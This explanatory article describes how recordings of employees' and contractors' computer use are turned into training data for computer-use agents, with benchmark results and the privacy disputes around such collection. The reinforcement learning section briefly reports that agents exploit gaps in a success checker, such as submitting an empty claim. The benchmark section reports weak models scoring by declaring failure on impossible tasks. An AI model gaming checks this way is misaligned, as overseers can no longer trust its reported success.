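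OpenAI and Handshake AI, a company that recruits contractors, asked contractors for files they had produced in past or current jobs, such as code and presentations, along with the request that had led to each file. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which relays a WIRED report, adds that OpenAI provided a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" for removing private and proprietary information. The contractors were paid and could in principle turn down the work, but the employers and clients for whom they had originally made the files had no say unless the contractors asked them.

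Bindley (2026), in *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*, a Wall Street Journal report, counted at least seven class-action lawsuits against Mercor in the weeks after the breach. The plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with its clients, and that the breach exposed screenshots from those computers. Mercor paid the contractors for their work, but whether they agreed to this use of the recordings is in dispute. The company says it strongly disputes the lawsuits' "speculative claims."

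SpaceX's plan is the closest to Meta's because it involves the company's own staff. SpaceX took over xAI, the maker of Grok, in February 2026. In August, Musk told SpaceX employees that Grok would learn from the company's internal data, including their contributions, and called the employees the AI's "parents", according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026). InternetUA's *Маск хоче навчати Grok на думках працівників SpaceX* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that SpaceX had not disclosed which types of data it would use or how it would protect privacy. The article doesn't mention extra pay or a way to refuse. Like Zuckerberg, Musk cited the quality of his employees, describing them as some of the best people on Earth, but he wanted Grok to take on their ideas and beliefs as well as their skills.

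SpaceX has also looked beyond its own staff for training data, and discussed buying customer records from defunct startups, according to *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026). The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that the investigation was carried out by engineers at Cursor, a coding startup that SpaceX was acquiring. The engineers were developing Grok Bot, an agent that carries out tasks on a computer by itself.

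## How recordings of computer use become training for an agent

Meta has not published how it processed the MCI recordings or how it meant to train on them. Researchers elsewhere have described their methods in detail, and some have released their code and data. The steps below come from that research, and Meta's method may have differed at any of them.

The fullest description comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, a project of the University of Hong Kong, the Chinese company Moonshot AI and three North American universities. They wrote a recorder that runs in the background on a person's own computer, had people record tasks with it and trained agents on the results. Turning an office worker's day into training data in this way takes roughly seven steps:

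1. Log every input event with its time.
2. Merge the events into meaningful actions.
3. Match each action to the screen just before it.
4. Cut the recording into tasks.
5. Work out the goal of each task.
6. Filter out errors and private content.
7. Train a model to predict the actions.

### From raw events to actions

An employee claiming a taxi fare might open the Category menu in the expense form, pick "Travel" and type "taxi" into the Description field underneath. The recorder might produce the log below, with time in seconds on the left and screen position in pixels on the right.

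```
02.310   mouse move     (655, 318)
02.655   mouse move     (668, 398)
02.910   left press     (670, 405)
03.004   left release   (670, 405)
03.590   mouse move     (664, 470)
03.820   mouse move     (652, 518)
04.105   left press     (650, 522)
04.198   left release   (650, 522)
04.730   mouse move     (666, 490)
05.020   left press     (670, 485)
05.111   left release   (670, 485)
05.640   key press      t
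05.702   key release    t
05.781   key press      a
05.850   key release    a
05.934   key press      x
06.001   key release    x
06.090   key press      i
06.163   key release    i
```

The example is fictional, but *ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prints real logs that look much the same. A real recorder would also log many more pointer positions. Wang and colleagues report that a typical task can produce thousands of events, too many to train on efficiently.

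Their program uses fixed rules to condense the recorded events. It joins a mouse press and release into a click, and a run of key presses into text. It combines Ctrl and C into one shortcut, and repeated turns of the scroll wheel into one scroll. It keeps only the start and end of each pointer movement.

The rules have to allow for overlapping keystrokes and corrections. In one log from Zhang and colleagues, someone searching for "github" pressed U four milliseconds before releasing H, so the program has to order the letters by when each key was pressed. It also has to apply backspaces. If the employee had typed "taci", deleted two letters and typed "xi", the program should still produce "taxi".

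Her nineteen events become four actions:

1. click (670, 405)
2. click (650, 522)
3. click (670, 485)
4. type "taxi"

These are also the actions the finished agent can take. Wang and colleagues list a dozen, including waiting and declaring the task finished. *CUA-Master* (2026), from November, still uses nearly the same mouse and keyboard actions. It adds separate commands for holding down a key or a mouse button, and lets the agent call other tools directly instead of going through the screen.

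### Matching each action to a screen

While the Category menu is open, it covers the Description field, and a click at (670, 485) would pick "Training", the item above "Travel". Once the menu has closed, the same click lands in the Description field. The program therefore pairs each action with the screen as it was before the action:

| Step | Screen before the action | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expense form with an empty Category field | click (670, 405) |
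| 2 | Open menu with Meals, Software, Training and Travel | click (650, 522) |
| 3 | Closed menu, Category set to "Travel", empty Description field | click (670, 485) |
| 4 | Text cursor in the Description field | type "taxi" |

This is a trajectory, or the beginning of one. Wang and colleagues add an image after the final action and pair it with the command that ends the task, so the agent also learns when to stop.

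To keep the image from revealing where to click, Wang and colleagues go back to before the pointer started moving and take the last clearly different image. In step 2, an image from the instant of the click, at 4.105 seconds, would show the pointer already on "Travel", which the menu has probably highlighted. A model trained on such images could score well by clicking wherever the pointer is, but it would fail when working alone, because nobody would have moved the pointer for it.

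In the example, that leaves about 0.6 seconds between the menu opening and the pointer moving towards "Travel". A recorder that took one screenshot every five seconds would capture an image in that interval about 12% of the time. *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) records continuous video at 30 images a second, which would give about 18 images to choose from. If MCI's screenshots were only occasional, many of the menu clicks it recorded would have had no usable image. Taking a screenshot at every click would capture the open menu, but with the pointer already in place.

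### Finding the task and its goal

In a recording longer than the example's four seconds, the program must also find where the expense claim begins and ends. If it cut wherever the employee changed apps, it would separate the form from the email with the receipt, and if it cut only at long pauses, it would mix the claim with any Slack messages she answered between those pauses.

Zhang and colleagues want their system to learn from ordinary office work, but users start and stop their recorder with buttons and can name each recording. The people who recorded tasks for Wang and colleagues submitted them one at a time, each with a written instruction. With MCI, Meta would have had to find the tasks in a whole day of uninterrupted recording, which neither of these methods requires.

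Once a recording has been divided into tasks, a language model can describe what the person was apparently trying to do in each one. Nayak and colleagues mention an earlier system, OS-Genesis, that also derives task descriptions from actions, in its case those of an agent exploring software without a set task.

The wording of the goal strongly affects what an agent can learn from the recording. A model might write the goal of the employee's four actions as "Set the category to Travel and enter taxi as the description". An agent trained on that learns only to operate the form, because the instruction already contains the right category. If the model has also seen the receipt, it might write "Claim the fare for Tuesday's taxi". An agent trained on that also has to learn that a taxi counts as travel. The first goal would suit the researcher's memo about dropdown menus, and the second would suit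 Bosworth's plan for agents that do the work.

Even a goal written by a person may need correcting. Wang and colleagues use a language model to turn vague instructions into precise ones and to score how well each recording fits its goal.

### Filling in the reasoning

A goal still doesn't explain each step. The employee knew that taxis go under "Travel", but she never typed this anywhere. Wang and colleagues found that training on screens and actions alone gave poor results even with more recordings, so they had a language model write an explanation for every step. Researchers often call this text an inner monologue.

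Zhang and colleagues divide theirs into four parts. For step 2 of the expense claim they might read:

- Observation: The Category menu is open and shows Meals, Software, Training and Travel.
- Thought: The receipt is for a taxi, so the claim belongs under travel.
- Action: Click "Travel" in the menu.
- Expectation: The menu will close and the Category field will show "Travel".

The last part gives the agent something to check. If the next screen shows "Training" in the field, the agent can detect that something went wrong.

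But the model that writes the explanation is shown what the person did. Wang and colleagues give it the recorded action, an image with a red mark where the person clicked, and an enlarged view of that spot, and it produces a plausible reason for the click. The employee's actual reason may have been different, for example that her manager once sent back a claim filed under "Meals". The invented reason does no harm for a taxi, but if she had picked an unusual category because of an agreement with a particular client, the model would probably make up a general rule, and the agent would learn it.

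Narrated tutorials offer better evidence. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model a transcript of the narration from a minute before each action to a minute after it. Meta never announced that MCI would record sound, so explanations of employees' actions would have had to come mostly from the screen.

### Mistakes, detours and private content

Employees also click the wrong thing. Suppose the employee had first picked "Training", noticed the mistake, opened the menu again and picked "Travel". A model trained to copy every action would learn to pick "Training" first.

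Earlier projects asked people to record each task without errors. Wang and colleagues dropped this requirement because an agent that has seen only perfect work can't learn to recover from mistakes. A language model compares the screens before and after each action and marks the steps that were wrong or unnecessary. The agent isn't trained to reproduce those steps, but they stay in the history it sees. It therefore learns to reopen the menu when the field shows the wrong category, "Training", without being taught to pick that category.

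A step that was merely slow is harder to judge. If the employee scrolled through last month's claims before filling in the form, she may have been checking how she had filed a similar fare or putting off the work, and the screens would look the same either way. Even the people who recorded tasks for Wang and colleagues did not always know the quickest method, such as a keyboard shortcut.

Developers also have to remove private content at this stage. Wang and colleagues had people review their own recordings before uploading them. A team member and a language model then checked each recording, and the team rejected any task that contained private information.

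### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning trains a model to predict what a person did from what they saw. Microsoft, which studies the method in video games, sums it up as the question "what action would an expert take here?"

The model receives the screen, the goal and the history of the task so far, and it assigns a probability to every action it could take. Training then adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the recorded actions seemed unlikely to it:

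L = −Σ log p(action | screen, goal, history)

The vertical bar means "given", and Σ adds up the results for all the steps. If the model gave the right click a probability of 0.6, that step adds 0.51 to the loss, because the natural logarithm of 0.6 is about −0.51. A probability of 0.9 would add only 0.11, a probability of 1 would add nothing, and a probability of 0.05 would add 3.0.

Early in training, the four steps of the expense claim might look like this:

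| Action | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| click the Category field | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| click "Travel" | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| click the Description field | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| type "taxi" | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Total | | 0.89 |

More than half of the loss comes from choosing "Travel", so that step influences the next adjustment most. If the probability of that choice rises to 0.9, the total loss falls to 0.49. Each example changes the model very little, but over many thousands of recordings it gets better at predicting what people do.

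The history matters because one screen often doesn't show what has already happened. Wang and colleagues give the model three screenshots and a short text description of each earlier action. Without this history, an agent shown a half-finished form might have no record of whether it had already searched for the receipt.

In most current systems, the model writes its actions as text, one token at a time, and the training loss adds up over the tokens. When the model must also write an explanation before each action, the explanation counts towards the loss too, and a hundred words of reasoning add many more terms than a single click. Much of what the model learns to reproduce is then text that another model wrote about the employee's work.

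The loss also measures agreement with the recording, not success at the task. The employee could have picked "Travel" by typing its first letters and pressing Enter. If the model predicted those actions instead, its loss would be high even though the form would come out the same. Likewise, a click two pixels to the left would hit the same menu item but might count as a different answer. When Wang and colleagues test their agents, they accept any click inside the right area and often several alternative actions, but the basic loss has no such allowance.

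Training can also use labeled screenshots alongside recordings of whole tasks. An agent has to decide to pick "Travel" and also find the word on the screen, a skill researchers call grounding. Nayak and colleagues had people draw a box around every visible button, menu and field in selected screenshots, and label each box. A recording like the employee's provides only one such example per click, for the item she clicked.

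### How small errors add up

An agent that gets almost every step right can still fail most of its tasks. If it has a 99% chance of getting each step right and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of completing a 50-step task is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%. At 95% per step, the chance drops to about 8%. To complete nine out of ten such tasks, it would need to get about 99.8% of steps right, which allows roughly one mistake in 475 steps.

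This calculation assumes that every step is equally hard and that errors are independent, but in practice one error tends to cause more. Behavioural cloning trains the agent on screens that people reached, and people claiming a taxi fare rarely select "Training" in the Category field. Suppose the agent selects it by mistake and the form then asks for the name of a course. If no recording of a taxi claim shows what to do there, the agent may well type "taxi" and carry on.

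But some mistakes can be undone. Wang and colleagues show their agent installing a browser extension from a folder on the desktop. On its fourth action, it left the correct page for Chrome's online store, and then it clicked "Sign In". When Google asked for an account, the agent returned to the correct page and installed the extension. The detour took six of its fifteen actions.

Agents often fail to detect that something has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues list errors such as repeating a click that has no effect, sometimes without end, and declaring a task finished too early. An agent can also do everything else right but not press "Save", in which case the finance department would never see the expense claim.

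### Inferring actions from video

Researchers use an inverse dynamics model to recover the clicks and keystrokes missing from a screen video. The model infers each action from the screen before and after it. For example, if the Category menu is open in one image, and in the next it has closed and the field shows "Travel", the user must have picked "Travel" in between.

Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* gives an even simpler example: if a "K" appears on the screen, the person very likely pressed the K key. Inferring a past action is easier than choosing the next one because its result is visible. The inverse dynamics model can infer the action from what changed on the screen, without needing the reason a taxi counts as travel.

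Such a model must first learn from recordings in which the actions are known. Lu and colleagues used the raw input logs from OpenCUA to train two models, one that detects when an action starts and ends and one that identifies its details, such as the position of a click or the text typed. They ran both on YouTube tutorials and trained an agent on the resulting noisy data. They then trained the agent on clean human recordings to correct some of the errors it had learned from the noisy data.

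In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) did the first step without people, by letting a program browse websites and recording each action along with the screens before and after it. On test examples, their inverse dynamics model correctly identified 95% of clicks, including their position, 86% of typed text, and 91.7% of actions overall. When they labelled the same videos with a less accurate model, training on the result made one agent worse than before.

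Some actions don't change the screen right away. If someone copies a line of text, the screen stays the same until she pastes it, perhaps minutes later. Standard Intelligence therefore gives its model images from both before and after an action to label it. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts*, an openly available model that uses ten screenshots covering about two seconds, comes with a warning that it can miss such actions or report ones that never happened.

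This method would have given Meta another use for the MCI recordings. Standard Intelligence trained its inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of contractors' recordings, then used it to label 11 million hours of video. With 10,000 employees, MCI could have recorded that much training data in a day. Meta could then have trained a similar model on the logs and used it to label public videos, and the agent itself would not have needed to train on employees' screens. There is no evidence that Meta planned this.

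### Reinforcement learning after imitation

According to Standard Intelligence, developers usually build a computer-use agent in two stages. They first train a model on screenshots labelled by contractors, then build practice environments where it learns particular tasks by reinforcement learning. The company presents its own method as an alternative.

Reinforcement learning lets the agent try a task and rewards the attempts that succeed. On a simulated expenses site, the instruction might be "Claim the fare for Tuesday's taxi". The checking program might then give a reward of 1 if the site contains exactly one new claim with the right amount, category and receipt, and 0 otherwise. *UI-Mate* (2026) sets up the problem in this general form. An attempt ends when the agent signals that it has finished or runs out of steps, and training aims for the highest average reward.

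Suppose the agent makes ten attempts and four succeed. If a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.4. One common method subtracts that average from each attempt's reward, so successful attempts count as +0.6 and failed ones as −0.4. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely, and the agent tries again.

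It no longer matters which steps the agent takes, so it gets the same reward for selecting "Travel" with the keyboard as with the mouse. It can also learn to correct its own mistakes, because it practises on the screens they produce, which human recordings rarely contain.

Training starts with imitation because an untrained agent would almost never earn a reward. If it had a 1% chance of taking the right action at each of the four steps, it would complete all four once in 100 million attempts. With the probabilities from the earlier table, a partly trained agent would repeat the employee's four actions about 41% of the time. Even a modest amount of imitation can therefore produce enough successes for reinforcement learning.

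Someone has to decide what the checker counts as success, and an agent will exploit any gaps. If the checker tests only that the category is "Travel", the agent may learn to submit an otherwise empty claim. Developers could use recordings of real work to choose which tasks to build. Song and colleagues, who used only imitation, suggest that trajectories might also help train a model that judges whether an attempt is going well.

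### Demonstrations as instructions

A company can also use a recording without training a model on it. *Work2Skill* (2026) describes a system that turns recordings into written instructions, which an agent reads when it gets a similar task. The agent never sees the original screens. For the expense claim, the instructions might say to choose "Travel" for taxis, attach the receipt and check the total before submitting.

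The agent in *UI-Mate* follows a demonstration more closely. The system splits the demonstration into smaller tasks and shows the agent only the current one. It moves to the next task when the screen shows that the current one is complete, however many actions the agent took.

Both approaches suit company-specific procedures because a single good recording may be enough, and staff can replace the instructions when the form changes. An employer could also use either approach to turn its employees' recordings into instructions for an agent and still truthfully say that it had trained no model on them. Nothing suggests that Meta did this with MCI.

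### What keystrokes and pointer paths add

For ordinary text, a keystroke log often adds little to a good series of screenshots. For example, the word "taxi" is visible in the Description field as soon as the employee types it. The log is much more useful for shortcuts, because a screenshot can't show whether someone saved a file with Ctrl+S or through a menu. It also gives the exact text when small print or scrolling makes the image hard to read. Standard Intelligence found that its agent learned typing more slowly from labels inferred from video than from contractors' real input logs, probably because of errors in the inferred labels.

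The passwords in a keystroke log create risk without helping to train an agent.

Researchers disagree about how much of the pointer's path to keep. Wang and colleagues discard nearly everything between the start and end of a movement, since an agent that can click directly on "Travel" doesn't need to imitate hand movements. Nayak and colleagues keep the full path, with events timed to the millisecond, because they want to support agents that control the pointer continuously. Standard Intelligence trains its model on small pointer movements and individual key presses, without merging them into larger actions. Keeping this detail makes sense for drawing or turning a 3D model, where the path is part of the work. The path can also matter in menus, because some submenus close if the pointer strays outside them on the way to an item.

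The path might also show that the employee's pointer stopped over "Training" for a second before moving to "Travel". She may have been unsure which one applied, but she may also have been reading the receipt or talking to someone at the next desk. The log couldn't show whether "Travel" was the right choice, and she might not find out until the finance department processed the claim the following week.

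## What experiments show about learning from human recordings

An early large experiment with mouse and keyboard recordings used the video game Minecraft. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI had contractors play the game while a program logged their key presses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers a player's actions from video, and had it label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web. An agent trained to imitate the videos learned to cut down trees and build a crafting table from the wood, which takes a skilled player about 970 actions. However, it built only 0.19 tables per hour, compared with the contractors' 5.44. It could make diamond tools, which takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes, only after further training with reinforcement learning. An agent trained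 with reinforcement learning but without the imitation made almost no progress.

Since 2025, researchers have tried similar methods on ordinary software. Training on recordings of people makes agents better at using it, but the clearest gains are in weak agents, and the largest gains depended on text or actions that another AI model had added. The people in these experiments were recording set tasks or making tutorials, so the results are weak evidence of what agents would learn from a large store of recordings of everyday work like MCI's.

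### How researchers measure computer use

The usual benchmark is OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a computer running the Ubuntu operating system. The agent works in real programs, including a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. One task is to reopen the most recently closed browser tab. Each task has its own starting state and a script that checks the result, so any route to the right result counts. In July 2025 the benchmark's makers released OSWorld-Verified, which fixed more than 300 faults, according to gentic.news. People completed 72.4% of the tasks, according to the same site.

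Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) reports a score of 11.1% for the model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, while Wang and colleagues report 5.0% for the same model. The two teams used different versions of the benchmark and allowed different numbers of steps.

He and colleagues also found that a weak model can raise its score by declaring failure. Thirty of the tasks in their test were impossible, for example because the software no longer has the required feature, and an agent passes such a task by declaring failure. Qwen2.5-VL-72B passed 86.7% of the impossible tasks and 4.4% of the others. Comparing an agent before and after training within one paper is safer than comparing scores across papers.

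### Four experiments from 2025

Wang and colleagues and He and colleagues asked people to record tasks. Lu and colleagues and Song and colleagues used YouTube tutorials.

All four teams started from models that anyone can download. Qwen2.5-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba, can process images but did badly at computer use. UI-TARS-1.5, from ByteDance, is specialised for computer use. The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

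| Study | Human recordings | Model trained | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | More than 41,000 set tasks | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | OSWorld-Verified | 5.0% | 45.0% |
| He and colleagues | 312 set tasks | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | WindowsAgentArena-V2 | 14.9% | 36.0% |
| Lu and colleagues | 39,000 tutorials | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OSWorld-Verified | 9.3% | 15.8% |
| Song and colleagues | 53,125 tutorials | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OSWorld-Verified | 1.9% | 13.0% |
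| Song and colleagues | The same tutorials | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | OSWorld-Verified | 27.3% | 31.1% |

WindowsAgentArena-V2 is a set of 141 tasks in Windows programs, which He and colleagues adapted from an older benchmark. Lu and colleagues' agent had already trained on human demonstrations when it scored 9.3%, so the increase to 15.8% came from adding the videos.

The public part of AgentNet, the dataset from Wang and colleagues, contains 22,625 tasks averaging 18.6 steps. The team recruited 634 part-time workers from among students, annotation companies and users of a crowdwork site. The work took six months and cost about $32,000, including the AI-written explanations of each step. At the reported speed of ten tasks an hour, the recording itself took roughly 2,300 hours. If MCI ran on 10,000 employees' computers, it would collect that many hours in about 14 minutes.

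He and colleagues worked on a much smaller scale. Two people recorded all 312 tasks in a single day, at about three minutes each.

### How much of the gain came from people

The agent from Wang and colleagues gained 40 points, but besides human recordings, it learned from large amounts of general text and images, labelled screenshots and 8,000 trajectories that other AI agents had produced.

Training on 27,000 recordings that contained only screens and actions produced an agent that scored just 4.4%. A 7B model trained on a similar number of recordings scored 18.5% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written an explanation for every step. Claude could already operate a computer, so the explanations probably taught the model some of Claude's ability as well as the annotators'. More human data still helped when explanations were included, since the same kind of model scored only 9.8% with 7,000 recordings.

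The experiment by He and colleagues separates the two contributions more cleanly. They first trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B on the 312 human recordings, again with reasoning written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its score rose from 14.9% to 17.2%, which is about three more tasks out of 141 and could easily be chance. Then they showed Claude the screen at every step of every recording and asked what it would do. When they added nine of Claude's suggestions per step to the person's own action, Qwen's score reached 36.0%, compared with 32.6% for Claude itself.

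The team also trained a model without the human recordings, using 3,120 attempts by Claude, ten for each of the 312 tasks. It scored 26.2%, nine points higher than a model trained on the human recordings alone, although it had ten times as many examples to learn from. Adding the human recordings to Claude's full attempts raised the score only slightly, to 26.9%.

The best result came from human recordings combined with Claude's suggestions at each step. Claude's errors add up when it works through a task alone, but a human recording puts it back on a sensible screen at every step. This method took 3 hours, compared with 900 hours for Claude's own attempts, because Claude only had to look at saved screenshots.

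For MCI, this suggests that the screens employees reached might be more useful to Meta than their clicks. Another AI model can suggest what to click, but a screenshot of a half-finished budget at a real company is harder to invent. Screenshots are also the part of the recording most likely to contain private information.

### Training without human recordings

Other researchers have trained agents mainly on artificial tasks. The agent in *EvoCUA* (January 2026) practised on tasks that a program could generate and check. It scored 56.7% on OSWorld, then a record for models that anyone can download and above the 45.0% that Wang and colleagues had reached. This shows that an agent can reach that score without a new collection of human recordings. It doesn't prove that artificial practice is better, because the two agents differ in more than their data.

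*EvoCUA* concludes that learning from stored artificial trajectories has limits of its own. Early trials with reinforcement learning brought steady improvement.

Practice tasks have also become much easier to obtain. In *CUA-Lite*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a platform, released in October, with more than 30,000 tasks that a program can check. They improved downloadable models with both reinforcement learning and training on stored examples.

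Human recordings may still have played a part, because the developers of the underlying models could have trained them on recordings or tutorials before anyone added artificial practice. Few of these developers publish a full list of their training data.

### Smaller gains for better agents

Training on the tutorials from Song and colleagues added 11.1 points to the score of a model that could hardly use a computer, and 3.8 points to that of UI-TARS, which had already been trained to use one. The team also gave stronger models relevant tutorials, converted into labelled steps, to read during the task instead of training on them. Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose from 43.9% to 45.5%.

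Those models were from the first half of 2025. By that September, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 61.4%, according to Wang and colleagues. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results as of 7 August, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% using only screenshots and ordinary mouse and keyboard actions. Intelligence-Indeed Agent leads the full table at 90.2%. Both scores are far above the human baseline.

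A model that scores 86.0% on this benchmark can gain at most 14 more points. None of the four experiments tested a model near that level, so they can't show whether ordinary human recordings would still help such a model. The models Meta was training in April may have scored lower. If so, MCI data could have helped Meta catch up while being of little use to the leading developers.

Developers also report results on a harder benchmark, OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Steel.dev, which collects the developers' figures, lists Claude Opus 5 at 70.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 70.5%, but warns that some of the scores cover only a subset of the tasks.

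These scores include credit for partly finished work. The strict version counts a task only if the agent passes every checkpoint. Claude Fable 5.1 led on that measure with 41.7% on 1 September, according to AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026). The difference matters in an office, because a finance department would send back an expense claim with no receipt, even though the right amount and category might earn the agent most of the partial credit.

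### Dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts

Meta originally explained MCI by saying that its models struggled with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. No published benchmark appears to score the leading models of late 2026 separately on these skills. But an agent that regularly failed at menus could hardly complete 86% of OSWorld's tasks. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise calendars, which all tend to involve menus.

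The weakness was easier to find in older agents. *OSExpert* (March 2026) reports success rates between 0% and 10% on unfamiliar interfaces and on actions that require fine control. The agents also took 5 to 50 times as long as human experts. Nayak and colleagues concluded the same month that finding the right spot on the screen was still the main obstacle for models that operate desktop software. But the agent introduced in *OSExpert* improved on these problems by exploring the software on its own, so a company could work on them without recording anyone.

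Every agent that Wang and colleagues tested step by step chose the right keyboard action less often than the right pointer action. Their own 32B agent chose the right pointer action 81.9% of the time and the right keyboard action 66.1% of the time. For an OpenAI agent from 2025, the figures were 71.7% and 57.3%. The keyboard figures include both typed text and shortcuts, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from shortcuts.

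An agent may be able to use a shortcut but not do so reliably. In repeated attempts to reopen a closed browser tab, one agent sometimes pressed Ctrl+Shift+T and sometimes went through the history menu, which took many more steps. Rewarding faster solutions might fix this without another recording of someone using the shortcut.

Keyboard shortcuts are rare in human recordings. They made up 1.5% to 2.5% of the actions that Wang and colleagues collected, depending on the operating system, or roughly one shortcut for every two to four tasks. Clicks made up around 60%.

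Still, a keystroke log has a clear advantage over video. The model that Lu and colleagues used to find actions in screen recordings detected 76% of clicks but only 8% of key presses other than typed text. MCI would have recorded key presses directly, which is the best technical argument for logging keystrokes, at least for shortcuts.

### Quality and quantity

More recordings generally helped, with diminishing returns. When Lu and colleagues trained an agent on half of their videos, its score rose from 9.3% to 13.3%. Adding the other half raised it to 15.7%. Wang and colleagues found larger effects from smaller collections. For instance, going from 3,000 to 10,000 Ubuntu recordings improved results by an average of 72% across three benchmarks. Recordings from Windows and Mac computers also improved agents on Ubuntu, so the skills carry over to some extent between operating systems.

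Standard Intelligence used far more data than any of these projects, training its model on part of its 11 million hours of video. It says that performance improves consistently with scale. The model can explore complicated websites and carry out a series of steps in design software, but no OSWorld score for it appears to be public, so it is hard to compare with the others. In *A Brief Fundraising Update*, the company says its early results shifted the limit on computer use from data to computing power. It had just raised $75 million, partly to pay for more computing power, so it had a reason to say this. If this is right, companies that can label public video well already face less of the data shortage that made MCI attractive.

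Training on more data can make an agent worse if the actions are badly labelled. Song and colleagues labelled the same tutorials with an older method that got 72.3% of actions right, well below the accuracy of their own. Training on the older method's labels lowered UI-TARS's score from 27.3% to 23.8% on OSWorld-Verified and from 18.1% to 12.9% on a benchmark of Windows tasks. Labels from their own method raised the Windows score to 24.0%.

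MCI's data would have been good on this point, because the logs contained the actual clicks and keystrokes. But Meta would still have had to infer the goals, and none of these experiments measured how much harm a wrongly inferred goal does when all the actions are correct.

The length of the recordings matters too. The tutorials used by Lu and colleagues averaged 39 steps, and the agent trained on them did better when it had 50 steps to finish a task instead of 20. Without that training, the extra steps made no difference. Nearly all the recordings used by He and colleagues had 15 steps or fewer. Their agent's score dropped from 36.0% to 31.4% when they raised the limit from 30 steps to 50, mainly because it did not detect that it had finished and went on to undo its own work.

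A recording of a whole working day contains many long tasks, so MCI data might have taught an agent to persist. It would have been less useful for teaching an agent when to stop, because nobody marked where each task ended.

A few well-chosen recordings can also help AI agents without being used for training. *Work2Skill* turned 350 selected demonstrations into written instructions for AI models to follow. The system beat the methods it was compared with on part of OSWorld-Verified and on a second benchmark, using four different AI models. A company could ask volunteers for that many recordings.

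### Experts and ordinary demonstrators

Zuckerberg told employees that models learn more from very capable people. No published experiment appears to have tested this for computer use by training one agent on skilled people's recordings and another on ordinary people's recordings of the same tasks. Nayak and colleagues collected about 55 hours of experts' work, covering 10,000 tasks in 87 professional programs, but without recordings from non-experts, there is no way to measure how much the expertise helped.

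The closest test used AI models instead of people as the demonstrators. In *Learning What vs. Learning How* (November 2026), a small model and a much larger one each produced examples for the same 107 instructions, and a checker accepted the examples from both. The small model typically took 17 turns to finish, and the larger one took 4. Before training on these examples, an agent scored 63.5 on a setup they did not cover. Training on the small model's examples lowered that score to 52.5, while training on the larger model's examples raised it to 70.2.

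Two demonstrators can therefore both succeed at a task, yet one's demonstrations can be much more useful for training than the other's. If this holds for people, Zuckerberg's argument may have some merit, and recordings of someone struggling with an unfamiliar program could harm training. But a Meta engineer who works quickly in VS Code might struggle with the expenses system as much as anyone else.

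*What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), a robotics paper, studies people who remotely steer a robot hand to put a mug in a box. Novices produce fewer usable demonstrations than experts and are less consistent, but the display strongly affected how well they did. Novices whose display emphasised the thumb and index finger succeeded in 441 of 600 attempts, compared with 320 for those who saw the hand's real shape.

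The information a model receives can matter as much as who made the recording. When the researchers in the experiment trained a robot controller on a detailed view of the scene, the demonstrations from the emphasised display gave the worst results of the three novice groups, with 46.3% success. When the controller received a few key points on the hand and the objects instead, the same demonstrations gave the best results, with 57.3%. If an experienced employee acts on things that are not on her screen, her recording may be harder to learn from than a beginner's.

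### Everyday work and set tasks

The main difference between MCI and these experiments is that MCI recorded whatever people were doing. Wang and colleagues let people choose many of their own tasks, but they asked for complex ones, rejected any with fewer than five steps and had every recording checked. They also acknowledge that their dataset leaves out everyone who declined to take part after reading about the risks. As Meta first set it up, MCI would have had less of that bias, but it would not have selected for useful tasks.

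The Minecraft experiment partly supports passive recording. An agent learned basic skills from web videos of players who were not following a researcher's instructions. It progressed to making stone tools after Baker and colleagues trained it again on smaller sets of recordings that matched what they wanted it to do. Meta could have used MCI recordings for the broad first stage and had contractors or volunteers supply the smaller sets.

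The relevance of the material seems to matter, however. When Song and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model tutorials related to its task, its score rose from 21.8% to 24.3%, but with randomly chosen tutorials it stayed at 21.8%. The model only read the tutorials, and training on unrelated recordings may work differently. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that more recordings of employees answering Slack messages would help an agent with payroll.

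*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) comes closest to MCI in its method. Its tool, NAPsack, continuously takes screenshots during normal computer use and can also log mouse and keyboard input. A model then describes each action in words. The aim is to predict what that particular person will do next, which is different from completing a task. If an employee always checks her email before starting on her expenses, a good predictor would open the inbox first, even though an agent would only need to file the claim.

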